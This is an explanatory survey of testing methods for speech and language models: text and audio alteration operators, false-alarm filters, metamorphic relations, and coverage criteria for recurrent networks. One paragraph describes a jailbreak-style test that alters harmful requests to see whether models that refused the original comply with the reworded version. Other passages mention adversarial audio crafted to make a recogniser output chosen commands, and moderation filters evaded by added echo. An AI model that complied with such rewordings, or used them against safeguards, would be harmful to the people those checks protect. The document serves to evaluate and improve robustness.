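Operators that are safe for speech recognition may be unsafe for other tasks, such as speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to a registered person. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) explains that a verification system computes a similarity score between two recordings and accepts the speaker if the score exceeds a threshold. The oracle is again simple, since a little noise should not make the system reject a genuine speaker or accept an impostor. However, pitch shifting changes the voice while preserving the words, so a rejection after a large shift may be correct.

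Li and colleagues built AudioTest for sound classifiers, which assign a label to a whole clip. It ranks existing test inputs so that those likely to reveal errors come first, which saves manual labelling effort. It outperformed the ranking methods they compared it with by 13% to 55% on natural recordings and by 13% to 40% on noisy ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested six content filters in *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* and found that all six missed some harmful recordings after alterations such as echo or reverberation.

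Audio language models take sound and a written question as input, and a tester can vary either. *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025) varied only the text, and rewording the wrong answer options caused the largest drops in accuracy. Some of the models' accuracy also came from the wording of the questions rather than the sound, so a tester who alters only the audio should first check how often the model answers correctly without it.

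DeepCruiser is the only tool in this section that measures coverage inside the network. ASRTest needs only output probabilities, while AequeVox, CrossASR++, ASDF and GATAS need only transcripts. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) covers 89 studies of coverage published between 2017 and April 2025 and has separate categories for recurrent networks and transformers. But no coverage study appears to have been published on Whisper or any other speech transformer, on speaker recognition, or on language models that take audio.

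## How do testers alter text without changing the right answer?

Words don't vary gradually as shades of grey do, so every change to a text is visible, as Huang, He and colleagues point out in *AEON* (2022). A single change can also call for a different answer. For example, removing "not" from "I do not like the movie" turns a negative review into a positive one.

### Why small steps do not work

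A language model's first layer looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, called its embedding. A tester could compute which way to move each vector to raise coverage, much as DeepXplore does with pixels. But the table holds only tens of thousands of vectors in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a short step from one of them almost always ends at a point that belongs to no token. No user could enter such a point as text, even though the model can process it.

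Rounding to the nearest token does not solve the problem. Words with similar embeddings tend to appear in similar sentences, and words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences too. Huang and colleagues measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, of embeddings in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The similarity was 0.846 for "reject" and "accept", and 0.978 for "Tom" and "Jack".

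Calculations inside the model can still show which word to change. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, score each word by its influence on the prediction. One of their methods replaces token $t_i$ with a blank and records how far the model's score $f$ falls:

$$a(t_i)=f(x)-f(x\setminus\{t_i\})$$

In "A boring and predictable movie", the word "boring" might score 0.75, so testers would try changing it first. They still have to choose a replacement. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 600,000 possible single-word replacements, and most of them produce nonsense or change the meaning.

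### Operators, from letters to whole sentences

Text operators narrow this choice, but each of them can go wrong.

| Operator | Keeps the right answer | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | "How" → "Htow" | "The food was not good" → "The food was now good" |
| Synonym | "What's the tallest building?" → "What's the highest building?" | A phone "100% charged" → "100% indicted" |
| Deletion | "I really liked it" → "I liked it" | "I do not like the movie" → "I do like the movie" |
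| Insertion | "The plot makes sense" → "The whole plot makes sense" | "The plot makes sense" → "The plot hardly makes sense" |
| Swap | "bread and milk" → "milk and bread" | "The dog chased the cat" → "The cat chased the dog" |
| Punctuation | "Great film" → "Great film." | "The teacher said the student was late" → "The teacher, said the student, was late" |
| Tense | "The acting is dull" → "The acting was dull" | "Who is the prime minister?" → "Who was the prime minister?" |
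| Paraphrase | "The shop closes at six" → "The shop stays open until six" | "Some guests left early" → "The guests left early" |
| Back-translation | "The film bored me" → "I found the film boring" | "free admission on their birthday" → "free admission" |
| Rewriting by a language model | "The acting was superb" → "The acting was good" | "a fresh perspective" → "a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" |

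A typo doesn't change the right answer as long as the reader can recover the word. Ren and colleagues describe a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. It keeps its answer when "How" becomes "Htow" but changes it when "medicine" becomes "medicwne", which is a failure because readers can still recognize "medicine". Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found that their tool went too far when it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. A typo that produces another real word, such as "now" for "not", is harder to catch because the sentence still looks correct.

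Whether two words are synonyms depends on context. "Charged" can mean "indicted" when it describes a defendant, but not when it describes a phone. Many tools therefore hide the word and have a model such as BERT fill the gap from the rest of the sentence. This avoids changing "He came to a fork in the road" to "He came to a plate in the road", an example from *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019). But a word can fit the gap and mean the opposite of the original, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gap in most film reviews.

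Whether an operator preserves the right answer also depends on the task. Changing "I watched the movie at home, it was nice" to "I watched the movie at cinema, it was nice" leaves the review as positive as before. But Huang and colleagues point out that the same change can reverse the answer in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. "I went out for the movie" contradicts the first version and follows from the second. Similarly, in Cho and colleagues' catalogue, a change of tense should leave the sentiment of a text unchanged but alter the answer to a question.

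Back-translation translates a sentence into another language and back, which usually rewords it. Any mistakes the translation system makes end up in the new text. He et al. describe a German notice on the Zurich zoo's website that offered children free entry on their birthday. Google Translate left out the birthday condition. If a tester used that translation as a paraphrase, a model that answered the new text correctly would appear to fail.

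Large language models can now rewrite the text. Cho and colleagues use ordinary code for simple changes such as typos, and a language model, Hermes 2, for paraphrases and other changes that require understanding the sentence. The results are usually grammatical, which earlier tools could not guarantee, but errors are harder to notice when the text is fluent.

### The dispute over swapping words

Researchers disagree about which of these operators are acceptable. In *LeCov*, a set of coverage criteria for large language models, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) use five: synonyms, random deletion, random insertion, random swaps and added punctuation. Ren and colleagues reject swaps because swapping words can turn "I saw a man with a telescope" into "I saw a telescope with a man". They use synonyms, changes of tense and repetition instead.

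The two groups use different oracles, which explains part of the disagreement. In the LeCov experiments, a second model judges whether each response is toxic or untruthful, without comparing it with the response to the original prompt. A toxic reply is a failure whatever the prompt meant, so a swap does little harm in toxicity tests. After a swap in a factual question, the judge may mark a correct reply as wrong if it relies on the answer to the original question, because "Did France invade Russia?" and "Did Russia invade France?" need separate answers.

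For classification, Ren and colleagues count a failure when the label changes, so their alterations must preserve the label. The telescope example does so in sentiment analysis, because neither version praises or criticises anything, but it can change the label in natural language inference. Banning swaps is therefore a sensible precaution for some tasks, but Ren and colleagues' objection to swaps also applies to random deletion, which can remove a "not", and to their own changes of tense, which can make two equivalent questions differ.

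### How often alterations go wrong

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) calls an altered text valid if people find the same relevant meaning in it as in the original, and natural if they believe a person wrote it. In the study, 378 participants assessed more than 3,000 texts, some original and some altered by nine methods that replace words to fool a model. Participants recognised 60.3% of the altered texts as computer-generated, and could often point to the exact word that had been replaced.

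Huang and colleagues measured how many reported failures were real. They ran four methods of altering text on five datasets, covering sentiment analysis, natural language inference and duplicate question detection. One method came from CheckList, a toolkit of ready-made behavioural tests. Of the 8,000 altered texts, 3,262 made a BERT model give an answer counted as wrong. They took 500 of these failures and had three people judge each.

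In 44% of the cases, the right answer had changed, so the failure was a false alarm. The judges found that 71% of the texts no longer had the original meaning and 57% were unnatural, while only 15% avoided both problems. It follows that 43% had both. Applied to all 3,262 reported failures, the false-alarm rate implies about 1,830 real ones. (The paper gives 1,435, but that is the number of false alarms.)

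These percentages are shares of the reported failures, not of all altered texts. An alteration that changes the right answer is likely to change a good model's output too, so invalid texts are probably more common among the failures than in the full set. However, the failures are the texts that need a developer's attention. Training on them can also harm the model. Huang and colleagues found that adding many randomly chosen test cases soon reduced both accuracy and robustness.

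### Filters for altered text

AEON, the filter that Huang and colleagues built, scores each altered text for meaning and for naturalness. Comparing whole sentences is not enough to detect a change of meaning, because a sentence of 20 words hardly changes as a whole when one word does. AEON therefore also compares a window of five tokens around each change. If $s_{\min}$ and $s_{\text{avg}}$ are the lowest and the average similarity of these windows, and $s_{\text{text}}$ is the similarity of the whole texts, the score is

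$$\mathrm{Sim}=0.1\,s_{\min}+0.2\,s_{\text{avg}}+0.7\,s_{\text{text}}$$

For naturalness, AEON hides each token in turn and records the probability that BERT assigns to it, given the rest of the sentence. The score combines the lowest and the average probability:

$$\mathrm{Nat}=0.6\,p_{\min}+0.4\,p_{\text{avg}}$$

One generation method changed a review that praised "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" of filmmaking so that it called the film "terrible". AEON rejected the new text because it scored 0.58 for similarity in meaning, below the threshold of 0.87 for sentiment analysis. Its naturalness score of 0.22 just passed the threshold of 0.21, which is the right result because the sentence reads well.

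Filtering reduced the share of reported failures that were false alarms from 44% to 26.2%, a useful improvement that still leaves many false alarms. The naturalness test may also discard the typos and odd phrasing that real users produce.

Huang and colleagues also tried neuron coverage as a filter. For each altered text, they counted the neurons that were among the most active quarter of their layer for that text but not for the original. This count tracked human judgements of changed meaning fairly well, and did better than AEON on duplicate questions, but the same measures predicted naturalness poorly. Coverage-guided generation keeps altered texts because they activate something new, so if new activity often accompanies a new meaning, the search may favour texts whose right answer has changed.

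Chen and Besenk filter the rewrites of a language model with a different pair of tests. The first uses a natural language inference model to estimate the probability $P(E\mid x,x')$ that the altered text $x'$ follows from the original $x$. "A dog is asleep" follows from "A dog is asleep on the sofa", but not the other way round, so a one-way test would overlook the missing sofa. The filter therefore takes the lower of the two probabilities:

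$$M_{\text{nli}}=\min\bigl(P(E\mid x,x'),\,P(E\mid x',x)\bigr)$$

The second test uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how unexpected a language model finds a text:

$$M_{\text{lps}}=\log\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(x')}{\mathrm{PPL}(x)}$$

Subtracting the original's difficulty keeps the filter from rejecting a rewrite merely because its source was unusual. A rewrite passes if the first value is high enough and the second is low enough.

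Their examples show that the first threshold is hard to set. Changing "superb" to "good" keeps a review of the acting positive and scores 0.74. Adding "albeit terrible" to praise for a fresh perspective arguably reverses the verdict, but scores only a little lower, at 0.65. A third rewrite calls a film a masterpiece "despite being a disaster to some" and scores 0.78. Human annotators nevertheless judged that most of the rewrites that passed the filter kept the original label. The method, guided by word influence and checked by the filter, found 2.3 times as many verified failures as simpler strategies did in small single-task models.

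A second language model can also check the altered text. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), one model rewrote programming tasks and another, from a different family, checked the results. On a sample of 100, three researchers agreed with 97% of the second model's verdicts on whether the rewrite followed the instructions, and with 86% of those on naturalness. However, some of the instructions were to remove a requirement from the task, so a rewrite could follow them and still change what counts as a correct program.

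### Relations that let the output change

Testers can avoid some of these problems by allowing the output to change. Cho and colleagues define a metamorphic relation as a requirement that if the inputs stand in relation $R_i$, the outputs stand in relation $R_o$.

$$R_i(x_1,\dots,x_n)\Rightarrow R_o(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_n))$$

"Same output" is only the simplest choice of $R_o$. In sentiment analysis, an added negative phrase should not raise the score. If $s(x)$ is the score, higher for more positive text, and $x+n$ is the text with the negative phrase added, then

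$$s(x+n)\le s(x)$$

The phrase "fresh, albeit terrible, perspective" is a poor test if the label has to stay the same, but it is a good one here because the tester needs to know only the direction of the change. This kind of test is weaker, though, because a model that gives every text the same score passes it.

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks from 44 of them. Most require equivalent outputs, and the next largest group requires different ones. Others have more structure:

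- Changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should strengthen the sentiment.
- If a text contains false news and the tester splits it into parts, at least one part should count as false.
- If sentence A implies B, and B implies C, the model should not say that A contradicts C.
- If the model names a one-way relation between two people, such as parent and child, swapping the people should reverse it.

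The third relation tests whether a model's answers agree with one another, and the tester does not have to reword anything. With these relations, testers do not need to check whether a paraphrase kept the original meaning, but each relation suits only a few tasks.

### Testing translation systems

Translation shows why testers need such relations. A sentence has many good translations, so a program cannot check the output by comparing it with a single stored answer. It also cannot require the output to stay the same when a word in the input changes, because the translation should change too.

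He and colleagues instead assume that similar sentences should have translations with similar structure. Their tool hides one noun or adjective at a time, uses BERT to generate replacements, and translates all the versions. In one example, Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" and the version with "cute people" into Chinese, but its translation of the version with "tall people" meant "I live on campus, I am tall".

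To detect this automatically, the tool parses each translation into grammatical relations, such as subject and modifier. If $n_r(A)$ is the number of times relation $r$ occurs in translation $A$, the distance between two translations is

$$d(A,B)=\sum_r |n_r(A)-n_r(B)|$$

The tool counts relations instead of comparing characters, so a harmless change in word order, such as moving "on Friday" to the end of a sentence, does not look like an error. It reports a sentence when the distance exceeds a threshold.

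The researchers started with 200 sentences from CNN articles. Translation errors appeared in 64 of the roughly 92 reports for Google Translate (69.5%) and 70 of the 100 for Bing (70%). When the researchers compared raw characters instead, the shares were only 55% and 58.8%. The errors included missing words, invented words and modifiers attached to the wrong noun.

A report counted as correct if either the original or the altered sentence was translated with any error, even one unrelated to the difference in structure. Both systems made many errors at the time, so some reports would have been correct by chance. The relation also misses errors that leave the structure intact, such as one noun replaced by another.

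*Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes several other tools that check different properties, including SemMT, which checks whether logical relations and quantifiers survive translation, and TransRepair, which also tries to repair the inconsistencies it finds. Cho and colleagues reviewed studies of translation in which reported false-alarm rates ranged from zero to 57%. These older results show that the relations can find errors without reference translations, but they are weak evidence of how often current systems make errors.

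### Testing large language models

Cho and colleagues ran the largest of these studies on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters and Hermes 2. They put 36 of the 191 relations into a tool called LLMORPH and applied it to question answering, natural language inference, sentiment analysis and extracting relationships between people or things. In 561,267 tests, the models violated the relation being tested 18% of the time on average. GPT-4 did so in 14% of its tests, Llama in 18% and Hermes in 21%.

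Failure rates depended more on the choice of rule than on the choice of model. The models almost never broke the rule about A, B and C above, but they failed 80% of the tests that swapped two people or things in a one-way relation. Cho and colleagues single out the swap rule for its low rate of false alarms, so the models probably did have trouble reversing such relations.

The datasets came with correct answers, so the researchers could also check what the relations missed. In about 27% of tests, the model's answer to the original text was wrong but the relation held, typically because the model made a similar mistake on both versions. In about 11%, the original answer was right and only the relation revealed a problem. Metamorphic tests can therefore supplement a labelled dataset but not replace it.

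People then checked more than 900 violations and judged 62% of them to be real failures. They checked up to three violations for each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% is not quite the share among all violations. *LLMORPH* (2026), a later description of the tool, reports that the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Bad alterations were the most common cause of false alarms, but comparing the outputs also caused some. LLMORPH treats two free-form answers as equivalent if a language model rates their similarity above 0.8. It sometimes failed to match "unknown" with a longer statement that the answer was not known. It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of Charles II's relation to Charles I, though both are correct.

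Repeating the test does not reliably separate real failures from false alarms. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so Cho and colleagues reran 99,099 violations nine times. Only 28% failed in all ten runs. Among the violations that people had checked, 21% of the real failures recurred every time, compared with 46% of the false alarms that came from a bad alteration. This makes sense because a text whose meaning has changed should get a different answer from the original text on every run. A tester who kept only the failures that recurred every time would also keep many tests with bad alterations.

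Even a confirmed failure is hard to fix. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that a failed test of ordinary software leads a programmer to a place in the code, whereas the cause of a metamorphic violation may lie among billions of learned parameters. Developers can add a guardrail or reword the prompt, but the cause may remain.

False alarms were far more common in a recent test of newer models. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) altered harmful requests and looked for cases where a model refused the original but complied with the new version. They tried 1,836 altered prompts on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and automatic classifiers flagged 312 cases. People confirmed only 19 (6.1%). In the rest, the altered request had lost its harmful intent, the model had not really complied, or both.

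The gap between 62% and 6.1% partly reflects the different tasks and oracles, but false alarms also make up a larger share of reports as models improve. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 alterations change the right answer and set off a false alarm. If the model really fails on 100 others, two-thirds of the reports are genuine, but if it fails on ten, one-sixth are. Testing a better model therefore requires alterations that change the right answer less often, or more people to check the results.

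## How is coverage measured in a recurrent network?

When testing a network on images, a tester can check each neuron once per input. A recurrent network applies the same neurons at every step of its input, so the tester needs another rule for what counts as new activity.

Write $x_0, x_1, \dots$ for the elements of the input, which may be slices of sound, words or letters. The network carries a state vector $s_i$, which starts at zero and holds what the network has retained so far. At every step, the same learned function $f$ takes the current state and the next element and returns a new state and an output:

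$$(s_{i+1},\,y_i)=f(s_i,\,x_i)$$

Most networks in the studies below are LSTMs (long short-term memory networks) or GRUs (gated recurrent units). Both contain gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step.

### Why unrolling fails

One way to measure coverage in a recurrent network is to unroll it, making a copy for each step and treating the copies as the successive layers of an ordinary network. DeepTest applied neuron coverage to recurrent networks in this way. Du, Xie and colleagues (2019) explain in *DeepStellar* that this works badly because a longer recording needs more copies, so the number of neurons, and therefore the denominator of the coverage formula, changes from one input to the next.

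The role of each copy in an unrolled network also varies from one sequence to the next. In an image network, a given layer does much the same job for every picture. But the seventh copy in an unrolled network processes the seventh item, which may be a verb in one sentence and a name in another, so covering a neuron in that copy doesn't mean the same thing for both sentences.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *RNN-Test*, tried unrolled neuron coverage on a small language model with two recurrent layers and ten steps. They counted each layer at each step as one neuron, which gave only 20 neurons. Coverage reached 100% after at most four inputs, even with a threshold of 0.5, and a search guided by this measure produced no altered inputs. This was partly because they reduced a whole state vector to one neuron. Counting every entry separately would make coverage harder to saturate, but the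 steps would still have no fixed role.

A tester could instead count each neuron once and treat it as covered if it exceeds the threshold at any step. This keeps the denominator constant, but it gives a long input more chances than a short one to cover each neuron. It also ignores the order of events, even though recurrent networks are used because order matters.

### Laying a grid over the states

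DeepStellar does not count neurons. It divides the space of possible state vectors into regions and records which regions the network visits. The tester builds this model in four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the network and save the state vector after every step. The sequence of states for one input is its trace.
2. Reduce each vector to $k$ numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the saved vectors vary most. In the two versions of DeepSpeech that Du and colleagues tested, the vectors had 4,096 and 2,048 entries, and $k$ was 2, 3 or 6.
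3. Cut each of the $k$ axes into $m$ equal intervals between the lowest and highest values seen. This gives $m^k$ cells, and all state vectors in the same cell count as one abstract state.
4. Replace each vector in the traces with its cell, and count how often the network moves from each cell to each other cell or stays where it is.

Dividing these counts by the total number of moves out of a cell gives transition probabilities:

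$$\Pr(\hat s,\hat s')=\frac{\text{number of moves from }\hat s\text{ to }\hat s'}{\text{number of moves out of }\hat s}$$

The result is a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each transition between them. The same chain applies to long and short recordings, so how much there is to cover no longer depends on the length of the input.

Write $\hat S_M$ for the abstract states that the training data visited and $\hat S_T$ for those that the test suite visits. Similarly, let $\hat\delta_M$ and $\hat\delta_T$ be the transitions in training and in testing. Basic state coverage and basic transition coverage are the shares of the training states and transitions that the test suite repeats:

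$$\mathrm{BSCov}(T)=\frac{|\hat S_T\cap\hat S_M|}{|\hat S_M|},\qquad \mathrm{BTCov}(T)=\frac{|\hat\delta_T\cap\hat\delta_M|}{|\hat\delta_M|}$$

Boundary coverage concerns states that training never reached. The distance between two cells is the number of intervals that separate them, added up over the axes. If $B_n$ is the set of unvisited cells whose nearest training state is at most $n$ steps away, then

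$$n\text{-}\mathrm{SBCov}(T)=\frac{|\hat S_T\cap B_n|}{|B_n|}$$

A grid with $k=2$ and $m=3$ is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the training set has one input, which visits (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2) in that order. The test suite has one input, which visits (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,0).

| | Second coordinate 0 | Second coordinate 1 | Second coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
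| **First coordinate 0** | Training and test | Training and test | Unvisited, one step away |
| **First coordinate 1** | Test only, one step away | Training and test | Training only |
| **First coordinate 2** | Unvisited, two steps away | Unvisited, one step away | Training only |

The test reaches three of the five training states, so state coverage is 3/5. Training produced four transitions and the test repeats two of them, (0,0) to (0,1) and (0,1) to (1,1), so transition coverage is 2/4. Three cells in the grid lie one step outside the training states. The test reaches one of these, (1,0), so one-step boundary coverage within the grid is 1/3.

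Tests with the same state coverage can differ in transition coverage. A test that visited (0,0), (1,1) and (0,1) in that order would also have a state coverage of 3/5, but its transition coverage would be zero because neither of its transitions occurred in training. No criterion counts such new transitions between states already visited in training, although they might well reveal errors.

Du and colleagues also define weighted versions of state and transition coverage. By default, a state's weight is its share of the state vectors recorded in training, so common states count for more. Testers can invert the weights to emphasise rare states.

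### How fine the grid should be

The tester chooses $k$ and $m$, which strongly affect the number of abstract states visited. Du and colleagues built the grid for DeepSpeech from 193,284 recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. In DeepSpeech 0.1.1, these recordings visited 595 abstract states with $k=3$ and $m=10$, 65,550 with $k=6$ and $m=10$, and 15.8 million with $k=6$ and $m=40$. A coarse grid merges states that the network treats differently, while on a very fine grid hardly any two recordings share a state.

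The researchers compared traces to see which grids capture something useful. They defined the similarity of two inputs as the number of abstract states that appear in both traces, divided by the number that appear in at least one. On a coarse grid, "This book is about science" and "This book is about literature" had a similarity of 0.71. The researchers then made 10,000 slightly altered versions of 100 recordings and checked whether less similar traces came with larger differences in the transcripts. A rank correlation of −1 between similarity and transcript difference would mean that they always did. The correlation was −0.54 with $k=6$ and $m=10$, but only −0.06 with $m=40$.

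The grid mattered just as much when they used trace similarity to detect adversarial recordings. Their detector has a speech synthesiser read the transcript aloud, then compares the trace of that audio with the trace of the original recording. The two should be alike if the original is an ordinary recording. With $k=3$ and $m=10$, the detector achieved an AUC of 0.89, meaning it would rank a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random ordinary one 89% of the time. With $k=6$ and $m=20$, the AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing.

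### Coverage of a speech recogniser

For their main measurements on speech, Du and colleagues took 100 clean recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed perfectly. They then added either 1,100 slightly perturbed versions or 1,100 adversarial versions. Each adversarial version was designed to make DeepSpeech output one of 11 commands, and creating the full set took about 12 days on four GPUs.

| Test suite | States, $k=3$, $m=10$ | States, $k=6$, $m=10$ | States, $k=6$, $m=20$ | Transitions, $k=6$, $m=10$ |
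|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean recordings | 67.9% | 13.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean and perturbed | 74.5% | 26.0% | 7.2% | 3.4% |
| Clean and adversarial | 74.1% | 35.4% | 13.9% | 6.4% |

On the finer grids, the adversarial recordings raised coverage more than the perturbed ones did. Du and colleagues suggest that this may be because the adversarial recordings had a higher word error rate. When a recording makes the network output entirely different words, the network will pass through different states, so coverage may just reflect the change in the transcript. On the coarsest grid in the table, the adversarial recordings did not raise state coverage more than the perturbed ones.

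Both enlarged suites also contain 12 times as many recordings as the original. Without a comparison suite of 1,200 clean recordings, it is unclear how much of the increase from 13.7% came from the alterations and how much from the number of recordings.

With $k=6$ and $m=10$, the clean recordings covered only 13.7% of the states, but those states accounted for 81.1% of the state vectors recorded in training. The recordings therefore covered most of what the network normally does, and most of the uncovered states were rare. Boundary coverage stayed at or below 0.2% on all three grids, even with the adversarial recordings.

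These tests measured the coverage of ready-made suites. Du and colleagues had already used coverage to guide a search on speech in DeepCruiser, the tool whose audio operators appeared earlier. DeepCruiser also lays a grid over the states, but it sorts the incoming sounds into cells as well, so the transition probabilities depend on both the current state and the next sound. This makes two further criteria possible. Let $\hat X_M(\hat s)$ be the kinds of sound that arrived in state $\hat s$ during training, and $\hat X_T(\hat s)$ those that arrived during testing. Input space coverage is

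$$\mathrm{ISCov}(T)=\frac{\sum_{\hat s\in\hat S_T\cap\hat S_M}|\hat X_T(\hat s)|}{\sum_{\hat s\in\hat S_M}|\hat X_M(\hat s)|}$$

As printed, the numerator includes kinds of sound that the network never received in that state during training, so the ratio could exceed 100%. Weighted input coverage counts only sounds received in training and weights them by the probabilities of the transitions that follow.

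The experiments used only basic state coverage. The researchers ran 20% of DeepSpeech 0.3.0's training data through the network, which produced about 90 billion numbers, and built four grids with $k=3$. They then ran the guided search for 12 hours from 100 seed recordings.

| $m$ | States visited in training | Coverage of the seeds | Coverage after 12 hours | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
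| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% | 17.1 |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% | 20.4 |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% | 23.9 |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% | 22.9 |

The search raised coverage by a similar number of percentage points on all four grids. Du and colleagues conclude that it is more effective on finer grids, because the relative increase grew from 65.5% to 416.4%, but this growth is mainly because the seeds covered less of the finer grids to begin with.

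The average word error rate of the generated recordings was also higher on the finer grids. The researchers explain this with a separate test on 10,000 altered recordings, where recordings that shared fewer states with their originals tended to have more transcription errors. With $m=10$, more than 90% of the altered recordings had a similarity of at least 0.3 to their originals. With $m=100$, more than 85% had a similarity of 0.1 or less. Almost any alteration leads to different states on a grid that fine, so the search probably keeps most of what it generates and coverage barely guides it.

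The experiment did not compare coverage guidance with a random search that used the same operators for the same 12 hours. It shows that altered recordings can raise coverage and cause errors, but not that coverage guidance finds more errors than random search does.

The percentages also depend heavily on the model and on how the tester builds the grid. With $k=3$ and $m=10$, 100 perfectly transcribed recordings covered 26.1% of the states in DeepCruiser's experiment and 67.9% in DeepStellar's. The two experiments used different versions of DeepSpeech and different training recordings.

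### Guided search against random search

Du and colleagues compared guided and random search in DeepStellar, but only on images of handwritten digits. Two small recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU, read the MNIST digits as sequences and classified them. Each search started from the same 100 images and ran for six hours on a grid with $k=3$ and $m=10$. The figures are averages of five runs.

| Search | Failures, LSTM | State coverage, LSTM | Transition coverage, LSTM | Failures, GRU |
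|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by state coverage | 87,596 | 97.8% | 53.4% | 69,777 |
| Guided by transition coverage | 41,614 | 97.8% | 96.4% | 35,228 |
| Random | 2,219 | 86.2% | 73.9% | 19,738 |
| Guided by unrolled neuron coverage | 300 | 65.4% | 26.2% | 244 |

On the LSTM, state guidance found almost 40 times as many failures as random search, but on the GRU it found only 3.5 times as many. The two networks were almost equally accurate, so it is unclear why random search did so much better on the GRU. Because state guidance's advantage varied this much between two similar networks, it is a poor guide to what would happen on a speech recogniser. Unrolled neuron coverage did far worse than random search on both networks.

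The test suites with the highest coverage did not find the most failures. State guidance found far more failures than random search, despite much lower transition coverage. It also found twice as many as transition guidance, which matched it on state coverage and far exceeded it on transition coverage.

The failure counts may also overstate how varied the failures are. The LSTM's 87,596 failures all come from altering 100 images, an average of 876 per image, and many may be near-copies that expose the same weakness. State guidance runs out of new states sooner than transition guidance runs out of new transitions, and it may then keep returning to the same few altered images, which would produce many similar failures.

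### Gates, jumps and patterns

A grid treats the state as a point in space and makes no use of how an LSTM works internally. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *testRNN*, base their criteria on its components. An LSTM has a long-term memory $c_t$, called the cell state, and a short-term memory $h_t$, called the hidden state, which it also passes on as its output. Three gates control them:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde c_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

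Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $\tilde c_t$ is the new information from the current step. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new information enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory appears in the output.

*Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), a longer paper by the same group, defines three criteria. One of these, boundary coverage, requires a gate or memory to take an extreme value at each position in the sequence. In the experiments, the forget gate's average had to rise 80% of the way from its lowest value in training to its highest.

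Step-wise coverage requires a large jump in the hidden state at each position. If $\xi^+_t$ is the sum of the positive entries of $h_t$ and $\xi^-_t$ the sum of the negative ones, the size of the jump is

$$\Delta\xi_t=|\xi^+_t-\xi^+_{t-1}|+|\xi^-_t-\xi^-_{t-1}|$$

For example, if the hidden state changes from (0.5, −0.2, 0.3) to (0.1, −0.6, 0.4), the positive sum falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the negative sum from −0.2 to −0.6, so the jump is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. But if the state changes from (0.5, 0.3) to (0.3, 0.5), the jump is zero even though both entries have changed, because the sums do not show which neuron has which value.

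Temporal coverage is computed over a longer stretch of the sequence. It divides the stretch into five segments, averages the hidden-state total in each, and labels each average $a$, $b$ or $c$ according to the range it falls into. A stretch might become "acbab". There are $3^5=243$ such patterns, and coverage is the share that the test suite produces.

One of the test models classifies IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with an accuracy of 86.2%. It pads each review to 500 positions, and the criteria apply to positions 400 to 500. Padding gives every review the same length, but a given position can still hold different kinds of words in different reviews. In the paper's illustration, "like", "horrible" and "fun" cause larger jumps in the hidden state than "movie", "really" and "had". A suite will therefore tend to score well on step-wise coverage if strongly worded judgements appear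 at many different positions in its reviews.

The researchers altered reviews by replacing words with synonyms and by inserting, swapping and deleting words at random. They state that all four operations preserve a review's meaning, although random swaps and deletions can change it. An altered review counts as a failure if its label changes and no more than about 5% of its words differ from the original. In a 500-word review, that allows about 25 changed words, which is enough to reverse its verdict.

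In the original tool, Huang and colleagues deliberately avoided steering the search towards higher coverage, because they did not want it to exploit the criteria. The longer paper adds a targeted search for use when random alteration no longer raises coverage. It takes the input that comes closest to meeting an unmet condition, alters it many times, keeps the versions that come closest, and repeats. For step-wise coverage, the distance that remains is

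$$J(x)=0.6-N(\Delta\xi_t)$$

where $N$ rescales the jump so that the smallest in training is 0 and the largest is 1. DeepHunter's loop discards an input that narrowly fails to raise coverage, whereas this search can build on it.

Guo and colleagues reproduce figures from Huang and colleagues in which the targeted search produced 63 failures in 2,000 tests of a digit classifier, compared with 26 for random alteration. But the targeted search also changed the images almost four times as much on average, which may explain the extra failures. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed that coverage depends partly on how varied the seeds are. When all the seeds came from one class, coverage stayed low even after thousands of altered inputs.

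### Coverage as a direction for the search

RNN-Test uses coverage to calculate how to change the input. Its first criterion, hidden-state coverage, tracks which hidden-state entry is largest in each layer at each step, because the largest entry probably has the most influence on the prediction. This is much like applying top-k coverage with $k=1$ at every step.

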